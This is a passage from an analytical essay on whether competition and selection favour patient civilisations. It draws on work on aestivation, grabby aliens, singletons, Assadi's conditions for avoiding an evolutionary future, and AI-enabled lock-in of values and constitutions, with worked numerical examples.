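A more unusual argument for patience comes from physics. To erase one bit of information, a computer must use at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of its surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its lowest temperature, roughly 10^30 times colder, and the same energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits.

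In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that alien civilisations may have expanded early, secured raw materials and then gone dormant until the universe cools, when the same energy will allow more computation. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. Even a computer running at a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero would get about 300 million times as much computation from the same energy as it would today, after a wait of some 270 billion years.

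A civilisation would find the full wait worthwhile only if its discount rate were below about 0.000000005% a year. A yearly risk of one in 20 billion of losing everything would also cancel the gain. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a sleeping civilisation would not experience the delay and could protect itself with many copies of its machines. Sleeping deals with impatience, but the plan still depends on keeping the yearly risk below one in 20 billion.

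They also suggest that selection favours patience on the largest scales, because civilisations with high discount rates would never attempt a project as long as interstellar travel. But a colony in the worked example has to plan only about 50 years ahead, so this filter would remove civilisations that ignore the next century while letting through many that care nothing about the next trillion years.

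The physics is also in doubt. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that a computer need not release its waste heat into the background radiation. The universe is full of hot and cold matter, and a machine can use the temperature difference to erase bits, moving the disorder into the colder matter. Each unit of order in that matter erases one bit, however cold the background is, so a civilisation gains nothing by saving the matter for later.

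According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all the usable order in it. Until then, it has reason to take as much as possible. Stars are meanwhile wasting usable order by shining into empty space, so a patient civilisation might have more reason to hurry than an impatient one. Aestivation doesn't imply slow expansion either, because a civilisation that plans to lie dormant first seizes its territory and leaves machines behind to stop newcomers from using it.

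### Would rich civilisations stop wanting more?

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026, first posted in 2024) argues that evolution would make advanced civilisations hold back. His argument begins with hunters who share food. A hunter with a large catch gains little by eating more, so she can feed a neighbour at little loss to herself, and the neighbour may feed her after a bad day.

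Vallstrom thinks that rich societies and super-AIs (artificial systems far more capable than people) gain little from extra resources. He cites evidence that human well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If societies benefit from stars in the same way, one that grew from one star to a thousand would have to reach a million stars to gain as much again. He concludes that wealth makes cooperation more advantageous and that advanced societies may have no incentive to settle whole galaxies.

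The argument is weakest where it moves from what benefits a society to what selection favours. Selection depends on the number of descendants, and a society with a million stars can have a million times as many as a society with one, no matter how little it benefited from the last star it settled. Cooperation does not solve this problem, because people can cooperate in order to expand, and settling an empty star deprives nobody.

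Vallstrom's better evidence is that birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, which shows that wealthy people do not automatically have as many children as they can. But the fall is recent, and selection could reverse it. If 1% of people kept having larger families and passed on the habit, and their exponential growth rate was 0.5 per generation higher than everyone else's, they would make up half of the population after about nine generations.

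Vallstrom also calculates that a single society could settle the Milky Way in about 500,000 years with probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. His explanation therefore requires almost every old society to hold back. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with their own hypothesis and suggest that a large civilisation might force others to conform.

### Why a few expanders are enough

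*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand steadily, visibly change the space they control and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. Quiet civilisations may be far more common, but they hold very little space.

Suppose only one civilisation in 10,000 is grabby, and each of the others keeps to one star. Hanson and colleagues estimate that a grabby civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the low end, with 100 million stars per galaxy, it would hold a billion times as many stars as all 9,999 quiet civilisations combined. Restrained civilisations would therefore control almost none of the stars, despite being almost all of the civilisations.

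The model was designed to explain why humans appeared so early. If intelligent life requires six very unlikely steps, the chance that it has arisen somewhere grows with the sixth power of time, so doubling the time makes it 64 times higher. Most intelligent species should then appear much later than we did. But if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, later species will have nowhere empty to evolve, so our early appearance is no longer surprising.

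The model also explains why we see no grabby civilisations, if they expand fast. If one starts a billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light, its first light reaches us only about 110 million years before its ships do, ignoring the expansion of space. At 10%, we would have nine billion years to notice it. Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

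These estimates depend on grabby civilisations being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without producing much that astronomers would notice. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. The sky would also look empty if we were the only civilisation within view.

The model also doesn't show that grabby civilisations would be impatient or violent. It leaves out why they expand and what they do when they meet, and it assumes that they keep control of what they take. In Hanson's 1998 model, expanders also reach the most space, but they abandon most stars soon after reaching them, and a wave of settlers could already have passed our solar system without leaving much trace.

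### Speed limits and defences

A civilisation gains less by burning resources for speed when its rivals already expand at close to the speed of light. A ship needs almost five times as much energy to reach 99% of light speed as to reach 90%. Yet if two civilisations expand towards each other at those speeds, the faster one takes only 52% of the distance between them. A patient civilisation would therefore lose little, even to a neighbour that cared only about spreading as fast as possible.

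Settlers from the same home are less safe, because they compete for the same stars. Suppose they make flights of 1,000 light years at 90% of light speed, and some colonies wait 30 years before launching while others wait 60. The second group spreads only 2.6% more slowly on average. But after 1,000 flights it is 30,000 years behind, and the first group has already claimed every star the second group reaches. Small differences in speed can therefore matter more within a civilisation than between two civilisations.

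Settlers could avoid this race by agreeing on a slower pace. Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants plunder space or develop it sustainably will depend on how strongly they coordinate. In an email discussion of his model ten years earlier, he had explained that coordination would be hard because the resources needed to catch settlers who break an agreement rise roughly exponentially with their lead. In the first worked example, they would double for every ten years of lead. Sandberg and colleagues are more hopeful, because a civilisation could decide on rules before launch and build in ways to enforce them.

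Wei Dai suggested in the same discussion that regions might need to hurry only at their borders, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that these would stay untouched for long. Dai's suggestion is more plausible if a region can keep intruders out.

Defenders have an advantage because they can build weapons where they need them. If only one ship in eight survives the journey, an attacker must launch eight for every one that arrives. However, Sandberg and colleagues note that attackers can gather forces from an ever larger region and send them all to one point. A defender might also threaten to destroy its own resources so that an invader would gain nothing, but this would not deter an enemy who wanted them destroyed.

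Phil Torres has argued that settling space would lead to catastrophic wars, since no government could police such distances. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this view largely flawed. In roughly 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe would protect everyone by carrying clusters of galaxies out of each other's reach.

If stars are hard to defend, rivals can take any that a civilisation leaves unused, so even a very patient one has reason to use a star's resources at once. If stars are easy to defend, it can save those resources for as long as it likes. But easy defence also makes arriving first more valuable, because whoever takes a star can keep it. A patient civilisation would then do best to expand as fast as its rivals and start saving only once nothing was left to claim.

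## Could competition end before its long run arrives?

Once every star has an owner nobody can dislodge, conquest no longer decides who holds the stars. Competition on Earth could also end, through conquest, a lasting agreement or defences nobody can breach. If any of these happens early, selection may not have enough time to favour patience.

### How much time selection needs

Under the replicator equation, a type whose annual growth rate exceeds its rivals' by s takes ln(99)/s years to go from 1% of a population to half. The table shows this time for three values of s, along with the chance that competition lasts that long if it has a fixed risk of ending each year.

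| Yearly advantage | Years from 1% to half | Chance of lasting, at a 1% yearly risk | Chance of lasting, at a 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 63% | 96% |
| 1% | 460 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | Almost none | 1% |

The type's chance of reaching half before competition ends depends only on the ratio of its yearly advantage to the yearly risk of competition ending. The chance is better than even if the advantage is more than about 6.6 times the risk. The patient family that gained two percentage points a year on its rivals needed 230 years to reach half, so a 1% yearly risk would leave it with a 10% chance. Nobody can measure the real risk, because competition has never ended across the whole world.

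### Bostrom's case for a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that unchecked competition could eliminate everything people value while intelligence and technology kept advancing. In one of his scenarios, people who exist as software replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently, until nobody conscious remains. In another, minds that only work displace those that also spend time on music, humour or love.

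Some of these pleasures might survive because they are useful. A display that uses a lot of resources can show that its owner has some to spare, as a peacock's tail does, so competitors might have a reason to keep dancing. But they would lose that reason if an audit could prove the same thing with fewer resources.

Bostrom proposed changing what competition rewards. Suppose the wealth of the minds that only work grows by 5% a year and everyone else's grows by 3%. A yearly tax of about 2% on the workers' wealth would keep each group's share of total wealth steady. But if only one country imposed the tax, the workers could move elsewhere and that country would fall behind. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, could prevent the harm. A treaty strong enough to bind every country might qualify.

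### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers a wider set of remedies. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still be good. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election, does not make a future evolutionary.

His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased, so most people would probably have rejected the change, but nobody could have organised a worldwide choice. Competition rewarded both patience and aggression here, since farmers waited months for a harvest and then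 used their numbers to take land.

Competition may seem weaker today because technology changes so quickly. In the age of steam, an institution with a 1% yearly advantage would have needed 460 years to grow from a 1% share to half, but steam power dominated industry for less than 200 years. Assadi expects selection to have more time if technological change slows.

He thinks people could avoid an evolutionary future through a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong defensive advantage.

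**World government.** The largest political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to empires and superpowers, and might eventually merge into one. National elites also increasingly agree, as their similar rules on human cloning suggest. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and international bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country that seeks weapons, but cannot use force against it.

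One country could also conquer the rest if its economy grew much faster. Assadi says the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. If that took 150 years, Britain's economy grew about 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. With the same advantage, a country with 15% of world output today would need almost 250 years to reach 95%, but with an advantage of 20 points a year it would need only 23. Several countries might speed up together, though, and a poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one.

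**Coordination.** In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered sites. They drew lots for the sites and each moved to the next site every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They enforced these rules themselves. Governments similarly agreed to limit the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer.

Agreements between rivals are harder to reach when one side could use its gains to demand more. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, so that country accepts 60% of the disputed land instead of fighting. The land may make it strong enough to demand the rest. Assadi discusses a proposal that countries deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty. If cheating brings in 100 and inspectors catch half of all cheats, a deposit of more than 200 removes the incentive to cheat. But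 no deposit would deter a country that expected cheating to give it permanent control of everything, including the deposit.

Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their agreements. The Underhanded C Contest, which asks programmers to hide malicious code in an innocent-looking program, shows how this could fail. In 2015, contestants wrote software that was supposed to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a weapon, so a country could pretend to dismantle weapons it had kept.

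Strong defences might let some groups escape competition. The ocean protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands from farming societies until sailors could reach them, and distance might protect settled star systems in the same way. Assadi does not claim to know whether technology will ultimately favour defenders. He adds that groups with uncompetitive values may first have to compete as hard as anyone and give up present consumption, so only patient groups may be able to escape this way.

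If competition always prevails when all three conditions fail, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each of these probabilities at 50% should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more, while 20% for each gives a minimum of 0.8%. But a world that had failed to form a government might also be bad at keeping treaties, so the second probability could be much higher than it seems on its own. These figures are minimums because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition, but they also have to be reduced for the chance that humanity dies out first.

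### Lock-in through AI

Recent writers on AI give more specific reasons to think competition could end early. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would train an AI system to enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and armed forces, and store copies of it in several places. It could then reload the original system to check whether later versions had drifted. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify the aims of the other's systems.

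Such a regime would escape two problems that have ended earlier ones: leaders die, and their successors often disagree with them. AI systems need not age, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

A regime could start with only some of these methods. Forethought describes rulers who can hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. If their risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. If the risk stays at 10% per period, they have about a 48% chance of lasting 1,270 years and will almost certainly lose power eventually. The argument therefore requires rulers to become safer faster than new threats appear.

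Forethought thinks lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely within our lifetimes. It expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by about a third this century, which would leave much undecided. The evidence is thin because nobody has built an AI system that could enforce a constitution or observed one doing so for centuries. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's case that this century could be the most important, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

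Values could also become fixed without anyone intending it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) used mathematical models of how norms change in a population that often uses AI. They found a prominent risk of lock-in when AI systems do not adapt as people's values change. Because this result comes from models, it shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

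*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts, more speculatively, that urgent, emotional issues will crowd out long-term planning until governments can no longer do it, while AI systems preserve the values of the period in which they were designed. In that case, impatient political decisions could have effects that last far into the future. The agreement on CFCs is a counterexample to the paper's claim that the loss of long-term planning is inevitable, since much of the damage the agreement prevented lay decades ahead.

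### The costs of preventing competition

Stopping harmful competition could require someone to control which values arise and how far they spread. Carlsmith lists possible bans on creating locust-like agents, and limits on reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. He compares the power needed for this to that of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

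The faster a banned type could grow, the more surveillance such bans need. Suppose one individual in a billion belongs to a banned type whose numbers grow 10% a year faster than everyone else's. The type would make up about 0.002% of the population after a century and half of it after about 207 years, so inspectors could miss it for decades and still act in time. Software with the same advantage per day would reach half in about 207 days, so inspectors would have to watch almost constantly.

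A government with that much power might be worse than the competition it prevented. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its people would have no better society to compare it with. Forethought adds that the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic. A regime that could design its citizens to be loyal would need less surveillance than other dictatorships, but nobody inside it would want to remove a bad ruler.

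Even a world government could not stop all selection. Its officials would still compete for promotion, and those best at gaining power might not serve its purpose. Assadi cites Hanson's worry that a government without rivals would gradually decay, as old firms and legal systems often do.

Assadi also doubts that people can do much about the problem. If competition has usually overridden what people wanted, it may override their attempts to control it. He suggests that coordination between separate powers may be more promising than a world government. That seems right for arms races, because each side can monitor the others without having to rule them. But an agreement would restrain locust-like agents only if its other members were strong enough to force them to comply.

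### When haste beats patience

If competition ends early, whoever is ahead then may stay ahead. Suppose two alliances start with equal wealth. One grows by 8% a year for 30 years by exhausting its soil and forests, then by 2% a year. The other uses its land carefully and grows by 4% a year throughout.

After 30 years, the hasty alliance has about three times as much wealth as the careful one. The careful alliance catches up after 88 years and holds about 90% of their combined wealth after 200. But if there is a 1% risk each year that whoever is ahead will take permanent control, there is a 59% chance that this happens before the careful alliance catches up.

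A patient alliance that foresaw this would have more reason to hurry than an impatient one. Permanent power that yields one unit of benefit a year, starting next year, is worth 20 units today to an alliance that discounts at 5% and 100 to one that discounts at 1%. The patient alliance should be willing to give up five times as much to win it. As in McBride and Skaperdas's war game, a low discount rate encourages aggression when victory is permanent. But the patient alliance also has more to lose from a disaster that destroys everything, so it might still hold back unless it thought a rival's victory would be almost as bad.

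Early lock-in would also preserve values that selection had barely begun to change. If the patient family in the earlier example owned 1% of all wealth today, it would own only about 4% by 2100. If an authority fixed everyone's share at that point, less patient owners would keep the other 96%.

The outcome would be different if the authority banned theft and conquest but still let people save and trade. Market selection could then continue without the risk of anyone seizing patient people's savings. The family would own half of all wealth about 156 years after 2100 if its heirs stayed as patient as its founder and the authority did not tax away the difference.
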